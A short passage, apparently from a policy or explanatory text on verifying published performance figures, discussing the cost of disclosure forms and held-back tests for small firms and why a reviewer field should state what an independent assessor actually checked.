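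The cost to small firms depends on the check. Filling in the form takes little extra work if a firm has calculated its figure properly, because it has already had to settle the event, denominator and exclusions. New test data and outside assessors are expensive. A small firm can run a smaller test if it publishes the wider interval that results, and several firms could share the cost of one held-back test.

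Independent assessors help with secrecy, privacy and tuning, but the public then has to trust their judgement. The reviewer field should therefore state what the assessor checked as well as who they are. An assessor who only read the supplier's summary has checked very little, but could sign as "independent reviewer" just like one who ran the software on new cases.
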